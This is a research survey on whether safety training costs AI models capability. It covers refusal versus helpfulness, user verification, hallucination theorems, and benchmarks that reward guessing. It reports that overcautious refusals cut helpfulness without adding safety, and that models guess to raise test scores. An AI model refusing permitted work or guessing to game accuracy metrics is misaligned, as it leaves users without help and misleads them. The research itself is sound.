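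They compared this method with training to refuse, using two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Refusal training had therefore made the other model less helpful than it could have been, without making it safer. The experiment doesn't show that the new method preserved all of the model's helpfulness, since neither model was trained only to be helpful.

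*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When a model answered safely, making the user's intentions ambiguous lowered the answers' usefulness by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when models responded to an ambiguous request with general information on the same topic, another AI judged 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than when they answered directly (52%). It judged 19% unsafe when models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Vague advice can therefore be less useful to honest users without being any safer. Choosing different information works better, as in the game with four states.

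### Finding out who is asking

The theorem no longer applies if the AI can learn whether it is talking to a defender or an attacker, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. Someone who has been bullied can describe what happened and how it felt, while an attacker might take longer to invent an answer. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often became more helpful after users clarified that they meant no harm, but some also became more harmful. Qwen3-Next-80B was the most useful model after users clarified, but its harmfulness rose four times as much as that of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose usefulness improved only modestly.

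Longer interactions give the AI more evidence about the user, but Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker can invent experiences or behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later. Past behaviour distinguishes attackers from defenders only if imitating a defender takes more effort than the advice is worth to an attacker, so this method is least reliable when the advice is most dangerous.

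Developers can instead check users before giving them access, as some already do for their newest models. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes stricter checks for riskier topics, with an identity check for moderately risky biology and an official biosafety certificate for the most dangerous topics. If developers required checks only for questions their models would otherwise refuse, honest users would lose nothing and could get answers they are now refused. Requiring checks for questions that models now answer would inconvenience some honest users, but Wybitul estimates that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user.

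The burden on biologists can be heavy even if the average is 0.85%, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access completely. An identity check also can't show what a person intends to do. Wybitul expects it mainly to deter attackers and help investigators afterwards. Mattsson and colleagues also suggest encrypting the advice so that only a defender can read it, but this has the same weakness, because somebody must first decide who counts as a defender.

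*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much early access might help defenders in computer security. In its model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write a program that exploits it.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Defender's expected loss | Frequency of attacks |
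|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 0.27 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.2 | 0.34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5 | 0.26 |

The defender's loss fell by more than a quarter when the defender had a better model than the attacker, but it hardly fell when both sides got a much better model. These figures are rough because five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the models' abilities in the game. Landolt and colleagues calculate that defenders should have the new model for 24 weeks before its public release, but that length depends on the value they chose for the harm done by delay. Honest users without early access bear part of that harm.

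Every way of learning who is asking takes some privacy from honest users. Mattsson and colleagues mention using people's past questions, their subscriptions and their activity on other platforms. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a check that can include a scan of a passport or driver's licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. Anthropic said the check would apply only to a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged, so that they could appeal. If developers used such checks for every sensitive question, they would have records linking people's names to their questions about diseases, weapons or computer security. A leak of those records could harm the honest users the checks are meant to serve.

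## Must a truthful language model answer less?

A chatbot may lack the information to answer a question, even if it has been told who is asking. It can then guess and risk making a false statement, or decline and leave the user without an answer. Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Several theorems suggest that a model can avoid them only by giving something up, such as accurate probabilities or the range of outputs it can produce.

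### Facts that appear only once

Risk scores are calibrated if they match how often people reoffend. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extend this idea to text. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over statements. The model is calibrated if statements it gives the same probability have that probability, on average, in real text. They consider whole statements because a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can be calibrated about the next word and still write gibberish.

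Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training data contain no errors and give no clue about which unseen statements are true. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false statements among those the model generates is then at least

share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

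where n is the number of training documents, and the last ratio compares all possible true and false statements of this kind.

Alan Turing devised a way to use facts seen once to estimate how often new facts will appear. If 20% of the facts in a large random sample occur only once, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A model that only repeated its training data would give new facts no probability, so it would overestimate the probability of facts it had seen. A calibrated model has to produce new statements about 20% of the time, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all the possible ones are false.

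If there are a million false statements about lunch for every true one, and the model was trained on a billion documents, the last two corrections total only 0.05 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 19.9% of the lunches it described. With five points of miscalibration, the minimum would fall to 14.9%.

More data wouldn't necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once no matter how large the dataset grows. Feldman's rare types cause the same difficulty for private learning. But the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times or follow rules, such as arithmetic. The titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so the invented references that made chatbots notorious probably have another cause.

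### From recognising errors to making them

The bound is weak when a fact has few alternatives. A person has only 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that works for birthdays and allows for users' questions and the answer "I don't know".

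They relate writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in classifying − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

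where δ measures miscalibration at the classifier's cut-off. The training that produces a base model tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

Suppose 20% of true birthday statements concern people who don't appear in the training data. For these people, the model spreads its probability over every date, so no date gets enough for the classifier to accept it. True statements make up half of the test, so the classifier gets about 10% of the test wrong if it makes no other mistakes. The model must therefore write false birthdays about 20% of the time. For a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, 20% of them facts seen once, the exact bound is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

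Some errors occur instead because the model is poor. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can fix mistakes like this, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the data.

These bounds don't make hallucinations inevitable for a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and the system would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. As in the perception-distortion theorem for images, the conflict between calibration and avoiding hallucinations comes from having to match a distribution,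 and an assistant's users don't need its answers to be distributed like text on the web.

### Saying something new without saying something false

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which false statements increased roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements.

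But giving up calibration may not be enough to rule out false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used similar assumptions to prove that a model able to produce any statement outside its training data can almost certainly produce false ones. If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, each unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so on average at least 99.9999% of the model's new statements would be false. In this framework, a model can avoid all false statements only by never producing anything new.

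This conclusion assumes that the data give no clue about which new statements are true, but real data often do. For example, a model that has learned one twin's birthday can work out the other's. Das and Srivastava also trained very simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. In the models' output, the share of new sentences closely matched the share that human and AI judges didn't accept as reviews. But these models only continue short sequences of words, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that can reason. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce its false statements without preventing it from making new statements.

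Kleinberg and Mullainathan, two of the researchers who proved the theorem about fair risk scores, allowed for learnable patterns in a 2024 study. An algorithm sees valid sentences from an unknown language, one at a time, and knows only a list of possible languages. Each turn, it must produce a new sentence. They proved that for any such list, some algorithm will eventually produce only valid sentences. Their own algorithm does this but loses breadth. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that the algorithm keeps moving to narrower sets of sentences because it can't generally identify the true language.

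A number game shows why caution can reduce breadth. Suppose a secret set contains either all whole numbers, including negatives, or all those from some starting point upwards. An algorithm that always names a number larger than any example it has seen from the set will never be wrong, but it will miss any smaller numbers that also belong to it.

No algorithm is guaranteed to eventually identify the whole set. An opponent could show it 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guessed the set of numbers from 0 upwards, then show it −1 and continue until it guessed the numbers from −1 upwards, and so on forever. The opponent would eventually show it every whole number, but the algorithm would repeatedly guess sets that left out infinitely many of them.

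In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this problem is very common. If no algorithm can identify the true language from valid examples, no model that writes one token at a time can learn to produce every valid sentence and no invalid ones. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to all algorithms and showed that letting a model miss finitely many sentences helps only a little. The conflict remains even for the class of regular languages, which are far simpler than human ones.

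The conflict disappears if the algorithm can identify the language, or if it also receives examples of invalid sentences. In the number game, the algorithm could assume that the set contains every whole number until it received one labelled as outside the set, and then look for the starting point. Kalavasis and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which can give a model examples of bad answers.

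A less demanding definition of breadth also makes the conflict much milder. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, for any list of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still cover at least half of the true language, measured as a long-run average. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, even if it knows the language from the start. An opponent reveals one sentence each turn and the algorithm adds one, so the opponent can take half the language, and the limit therefore doesn't come only from avoiding errors.

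Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives an example with too many possible languages to list, in which an algorithm can cover only a negligible share of the true language, however many errors it is allowed. The conflict between breadth and accuracy can also return when an algorithm has to cover a language promptly. According to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), such an algorithm can't always avoid errors completely, though it can keep them rare. These results describe endless games against a worst-case opponent, so they can't show how much breadth a real chatbot would lose.

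### How tests reward guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

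p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints two). A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show OpenAI's figures with different penalties applied.

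| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. When it gave an answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With large enough penalties, both models would still have scored better by never answering, though they might have declined more often if they had known about the penalties.

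Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two earlier reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognise what they didn't know. But o4-mini hardly ever declined.

The two-point gap doesn't measure how many points a model loses by abstaining, because the models differ in other ways. gpt-5-thinking-mini might have gained more than two points by guessing on the questions it declined. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, a model wrote two separate answers to each SimpleQA question, checked whether they agreed,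 and declined to answer if they didn't.

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question and tried penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the model used its second look to choose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they still answered too often even when the question stated the penalty for a mistake.

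### Whether abstaining is an alignment tax

Honesty reduces measured performance if a test counts only right answers, because the highest-scoring policy is to guess every time and a rule against unsupported guesses forbids that. If wrong answers carry a penalty that reflects the harm they do, the best policy already includes declining when confidence is too low. By the constrained-optimum lemma, requiring a model to follow that policy doesn't lower its score. In both cases the requirement leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a lower accuracy score isn't evidence of lost knowledge.

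The number of right answers a model loses by declining questions depends on how uncertain it is. If it declines 1,000 questions about birthdays it has never seen, it loses about three right answers and avoids 997 wrong ones. If it declines 1,000 questions on which it is 45% sure, it loses 450 right answers and avoids 550 wrong ones. The latter exchange would be good for a doctor checking a dose but bad for a programmer who can test each suggestion in a second. A model that declines both kinds of question would therefore be less useful to the programmer, which is a real alignment tax. Developers can reduce it by letting users choose how confident the model must be before it answers, or by having the model give its best guess and state how unsure it is.

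Checking for uncertainty also takes computing power. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested needs two answers and a comparison, while the ordinary model needs only one answer. In Leike's unit, the tax is therefore more than 100% if the two answers are of ordinary length. A developer could reduce the tax by using the safeguard only for questions where a mistake would be serious.

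## Does safety training interfere with capability inside the model?

A model that declines to answer a question keeps its knowledge. Safety training could do more lasting damage if it alters parameters that the model also needs for other tasks. Yao assumed such a conflict between safety and capability. Other researchers have tried to work out how large the conflict should be and how far a developer can avoid it.

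### The angle between safety and capability

Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space. To estimate how strongly a concept is present, a researcher multiplies each number in the representation by the corresponding number in the concept's direction and adds up the results. The evidence is best for simple concepts. For example, whether a chatbot refuses a request seems to depend largely on a single direction.

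Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, builds a theory of the tax on this hypothesis. It has three ingredients:

- The safety direction is the one along which a representation becomes safer.
- A capability direction is the one in which a small change most improves some ability, such as arithmetic.
- The budget, B, is the furthest that safety training may shift the representation. It stands in for the KL penalty, because for small shifts the KL grows with the square of the distance.

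The safety gain is the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, and the capability change is the part that lies along the capability direction. Moving at right angles to both uses up budget without affecting either, so only the plane containing the two directions matters. In that plane, the shift can reach any point in a circle of radius B. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain S that is compatible with a capability change C is

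S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Young defines the tax rate as the square of cos α. With several capabilities, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the span of the capability directions. The table gives some values for a budget of one.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with no change in capability | Capability change at the maximum safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 3% | 0.985 | +0.17 |
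| 90° | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 100° | 3% | 0.985 | −0.17 |
| 135° | 50% | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 180° | 100% | 0 | −1 |

At both 80° and 100°, a developer who holds capability constant still gets 98.5% of the possible safety gain. But maximizing safety raises capability at 80° and lowers it at 100°. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate is the same whether capability rises or falls. Young overlooks this in treating an angle of zero as the worst case, where "any safety gain requires capability loss". The worst case is actually 180°, because S equals C in the formula at zero, so every safety gain there brings an equal gain in capability.

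The theorem also doesn't set a minimum loss of capability unless the budget is fixed. At any angle except 0° or 180°, a developer can reach the same safety gain with no change in capability by moving the representation further in a different direction. This multiplies the required KL by 1/(1 − tax rate), which raises it by 3% at 100° and doubles it at 135°. However, the theory holds only for small shifts, since the directions may rotate as the model changes.

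Young applies the same geometry to conflicts between two safety goals, and concludes that holding a capability fixed can improve the tradeoff between them. But holding a capability fixed removes options, which can't improve the best available result. Suppose the two safety directions are at right angles, and the capability direction has an overlap (cosine) of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. The parts of the safety directions that leave the capability unchanged are closer together than the full directions, at about 71° instead of 90°. They are also shorter, so the largest possible gain on either goal alone falls from 1 to 0.87. The largest equal gain on both is 0.71 with or without the restriction. The tradeoff appears to improve because Young measures the gain on each goal as a share of the largest gain still possible on that goal, which the restriction has reduced.

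### Accidental and lasting overlap

Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles. Young estimates how much this crowding adds to the tax. The squared overlaps between the safety direction and d perpendicular axes add up to one, so the average squared overlap with a randomly chosen direction is 1/d. With m′ unrelated capabilities, the expected addition to the tax rate is

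m′ / d

For 100 unrelated capabilities, that is 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384.

The rest of the tax rate, which Young calls irreducible, comes from overlaps that reflect how concepts are related in the data and would remain however many dimensions the model had. If safety has an irreducible overlap of 0.3 with one capability, that adds 9 percentage points at any model size. The total would be about 11.4% in the smaller model and 9.6% in the larger one.

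A larger model may also have more capabilities to protect. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, here from 100 to 400, the accidental part of the tax stays at 2.4%. Young's calculation also assumes that models pack unrelated concepts at random, whereas real models learn structured representations. Even if the overlaps were random, they would be as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of them should improve capabilities.

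Young's examples of lasting overlap are persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which includes the knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds. These examples are less convincing than the mathematics. Safety training usually aims to teach a model when to use its knowledge of chemistry, and the direction for recognising a dangerous request needn't overlap with the direction for solving a chemistry problem. Young concedes that distinguishing homework from a plan to make a weapon may take more than one dimension. If the two requests are identical, no arrangement of directions will help, because the AI can't tell who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues studied this obstacle.

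### Why a small push costs little

In Young's theory, the tax is zero when safety and capability are at right angles. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, found that steering still causes some loss even when it favours neither right nor wrong answers on average. Steering adds a vector to a model's representations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Researchers find the vector by comparing the model's representations of, for example, harmful and harmless statements.

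One proven bound covers alignment, and another covers helpfulness. Alignment here is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. If the push separates the two kinds of answer cleanly, alignment at first rises roughly in proportion to the size of the push, then levels off near its maximum of one.

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Wolf and colleagues assume that the push changes the scores of right and wrong answers at random. An answer's probability is proportional to its weight, which is e raised to its score. If two wrong answers start with a score of 0, and the push raises one score by x and lowers the other by x, their combined weight goes from 2 to e^x + e^(−x), which is approximately 2 + x² for small x. The increase is 0.5% for x = 0.1 and 54% for x = 1. The loss of helpfulness therefore grows with the square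 of the push while the push is small.

The table uses made-up values within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments, and leaves out constants that loosen the second bound.

| Size of push | Alignment (from −1 to 1) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 79.5% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 49% |

A push of 1 achieves most of the improvement and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. A push of 5 brings little more improvement than a push of 2 and lowers accuracy by another 24 points.

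Tests on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, gave curves of roughly these shapes. A push of 2.5 was enough to turn alignment from negative to positive, while scores fell moderately on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and genetics. Wolf and colleagues also steered the chat version of the model towards harmful and racist answers. In their theory, a push in that direction reduces helpfulness just as a push towards safety does, so the loss comes from steering itself. They expect ordinary training to have an advantage over steering, because its many small changes needn't add random noise to everything else.

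### Adding capability to a safe model

Developers often train a finished, safe model further on a specialised task, which can make it less safe. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to prevent this.

The first is to limit the alignment loss, by mixing safety examples into the new training data and penalising the model if it departs from them. If λ is the strength of the penalty, Chen and colleagues proved that the loss of capability is at most

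λ × (sum over shared prompts of the prompt's share of the safety data × the disagreement about its answer)

Shared prompts are those that appear in both the safety data and the task data, and disagreement is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the safety data are shared, the disagreement on each is 2, and λ is 0.5. The loss is then at most 0.1, so the model's probability for the desired answers is at most about 10% lower on average. If there are no shared prompts, the bound is zero no matter how strong the penalty is.

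Safety also depends on how closely the safety examples resemble the model's original safety data, which an outside developer may not have. Increasing λ lowers the bound on lost safety but does not eliminate the part that depends on the mismatch between the two datasets.

The second strategy, which needs no safety data, limits how far the parameters can move from those of the safe model. The loss of safety is at most the allowed distance multiplied by how steeply safety can change near the starting point. Chen and colleagues' formula for capability can't be right for very tight limits, because it implies some improvement even as the allowed distance approaches zero.

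Despite the word "fundamental" in the title, these theorems only set upper bounds on the losses, and none proves that a developer must lose anything. The result about shared prompts also assumes that the model can learn the best answers to both sets of prompts at once. This assumption excludes the interference that Young's theory describes, where training on one kind of prompt disturbs the model's handling of another.

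The experiments agree with the theorems but provide little evidence about safety. Chen and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B on Orca, a collection of general tasks such as summarising and reasoning, and measured "safety" by how well the model kept matching Orca's answers. As expected, it matched them better when the substitute examples came from GPT-4, which had also written Orca's answers. The model lost the least capability when trained on computer code, whose prompts hardly overlap with Orca's. Limiting changes to the parameters preserved alignment well but held back capability more than using substitute examples did.

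### Steering updates away from existing abilities

If safety training does harm by changing what a model does on ordinary tasks, a developer could forbid such changes. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They record the inputs that reach each layer when the model works on 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code, find the directions that these inputs hardly use, and let safety training change the layer's response only to those directions.

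Suppose a layer adds two inputs with weights of 2 and 3, and the second input is zero in every recorded example. Changing the second weight from 3 to 7 doesn't affect the layer's output on any of those examples. But if a harmful request makes both inputs equal to one, the change raises the output from 5 to 9, and the model can learn to respond differently.

Niu and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning, using another model to judge the safety of their answers. The table shows scores before and after this training.

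| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| School maths, GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| Olympiad problems | 5.7% → 5.0% | 37.8% → 39.0% |
| Following instructions, AlpacaEval | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

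Young describes this work as consistent with the theory, but not as evidence for it. Young also writes that the losses were small except in maths and coding, but the largest loss was 2.9 points, on following instructions, and no maths or coding score fell by more than 0.7 points.

Niu and colleagues also ran the training without their restriction. The model became safe but lost much of its general ability. Adding the usual KL penalty preserved the ability but severely weakened the safety training. Their method did well on both, which suggests that much of the loss in the unrestricted run was avoidable. But it still involved a tradeoff. Raising the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000 improved general ability but made safety worse, because protecting more of the model's behaviour leaves fewer directions in which training can change the model.

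*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a kind of protection that works on gradients and uses fewer computing resources. Every few steps, the algorithm calculates which parameter changes would improve performance on two small sets of examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then removes those directions from the safety update. If the safety update is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the parameters change by (0, 4). To a first approximation, performance on the protected examples stays the same.

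The experimenters applied two rounds of safety training to each of two models and tested how well they followed instructions.

| Model | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |

Qwen recovered nearly all of its loss, but Llama remained almost ten points below its starting score. Llama also learned less safety on some tests, including WildChat, where it scored 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without. Protecting two directions did not preserve all of Qwen's capabilities, since its general knowledge score was 1.5 points lower with projection than after ordinary training.

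Protected directions also go out of date as the model changes. When they were calculated only once, at the start, the method no longer preserved Qwen's factual accuracy. Recalculating them takes time. In one comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes, so part of the performance tax became a development tax. Training with general data mixed in, a common alternative, took more than four hours.

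### No separate place for safety

Both methods need enough room to add safety without disturbing other abilities, but safety doesn't have to occupy a region of its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of such a region in five Llama and Qwen models.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared each model's parameters before and after alignment, and picked out the directions in which the parameters had changed most. If those directions were specific to safety, a developer could protect them during later training, or filter harmful changes out of them. The researchers then trained the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along the chosen directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones, so they seem to be directions in which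 any training has a large effect.

Next, they trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. For Qwen2.5 3B, this raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the supposed safety directions from the change that training made to the model reduced both increases together. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced harmfulness no faster but shrank the maths gain faster.

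The study also compared the main directions in which different kinds of training changed the weights. If harmful training and alignment both acted on a common safety region, their overlap should have been the largest. But in the aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with maths training. The results were similar for representations, where two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with maths prompts.

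Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning, which is a problem for filtering harm out of a finished update. The finding is weaker evidence that safety training must reduce capability, because their measure of overlap, like Young's tax rate, ignores sign. A change and its exact reverse would have an overlap of 100%. Two kinds of training can therefore use the same directions and help each other. Niu and colleagues' results also suggest that a developer who plans ahead can often find other directions.

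The overlaps were still larger than chance would predict, which is evidence against their being accidental effects of crowding. Some of Young's other assumptions also favour a low estimate of the alignment tax. The theory covers average performance on ordinary inputs, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against determined attackers.

### Measuring the irreducible part

Young proposes to separate the two parts of the tax by measuring it on each task in models with different numbers of dimensions. If the tax on a task keeps falling as the number of dimensions grows, the overlap was accidental, but if it levels off above zero, some of the overlap is lasting.

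*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports instruction-following scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after ordinary safety training, which allow a rough first attempt at an answer. The scores cover two training methods. One has the model imitate safe answers, and the other trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Parameters | Points lost, imitation | Points lost, pairs | Safety score afterwards, imitation | Safety score afterwards, pairs |
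|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.4 | 6.5 | 86.5 | 74.8 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 2.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 1.1 | 90.5 | 63.6 |

The capability loss shrinks as the model grows when training uses pairs of answers, as it would if the overlap were accidental, but not when training uses imitation. However, the models also ended at different levels of safety, and the 3-billion-parameter model may have lost less under imitation because it learned less. A proper test would require training models of every size to the same safety score.

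Even then, a loss that levels off wouldn't prove that the overlap is lasting, because larger models may have more abilities competing for space. Measuring the overlap directly, including its sign, would help. If unrelated directions are random, their overlap in a model with 4,096 dimensions should be about 0.016, positive or negative, so an overlap of −0.1 would be very unlikely to be accidental. Researchers could also train several copies of a model on the same data from different random starting points. An accidental overlap should change sign from copy to copy and average to zero, while a lasting one should remain.

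Even a lasting negative overlap would be irreducible only for that training data and that definition of safety. To show that the overlap reduces capability, researchers would have to use it to predict which abilities suffer, then compare the safe model with one trained the same way but without the safety requirement.

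## What safety training has cost in measured performance

Few published experiments compare a safe model with one trained the same way but without the safety requirement. Most compare a model's test scores before and after safety training, and their results range from large losses to small gains.

### Early results, 2021–2024

The oldest measurements are of models that are long out of date. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with RLHF, its scores fell on some public language tests. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the RLHF.

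The effect of training also depended on model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. The gains came on questions asked without worked examples. They may not reflect new abilities, because an assistant has learned that a question calls for an answer. The prompt that Askell and colleagues used lowered scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at every model size, and the loss didn't shrink in larger models.

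Lin and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tried was model averaging, which sets each parameter somewhere between its values before and after RLHF. This takes no further training, and a developer can try several mixtures and keep the best. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a slight loss remained after averaging. Canale describes the alignment tax in this work as a kind of forgetting, which would also explain why continued training on text prediction helped InstructGPT.

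### Reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from models that reason before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a version of the open model Qwen that other researchers had trained to reason. They then trained it to refuse 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every refusal follows the same short reasoning. SafeChain, made by another team, contains long reasoning specific to each question.

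The table shows accuracy on three tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) | General maths (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
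| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

Here too, the sign of the tax depends on the baseline. The SafeChain model scores 7.1 points lower than the reasoning model, which is a positive tax, but 15.5 points higher than the original Qwen, which is a negative one. Neither comparison holds safety constant, because the SafeChain model gives far fewer harmful answers than the reasoning model and almost twice as many as the original Qwen.

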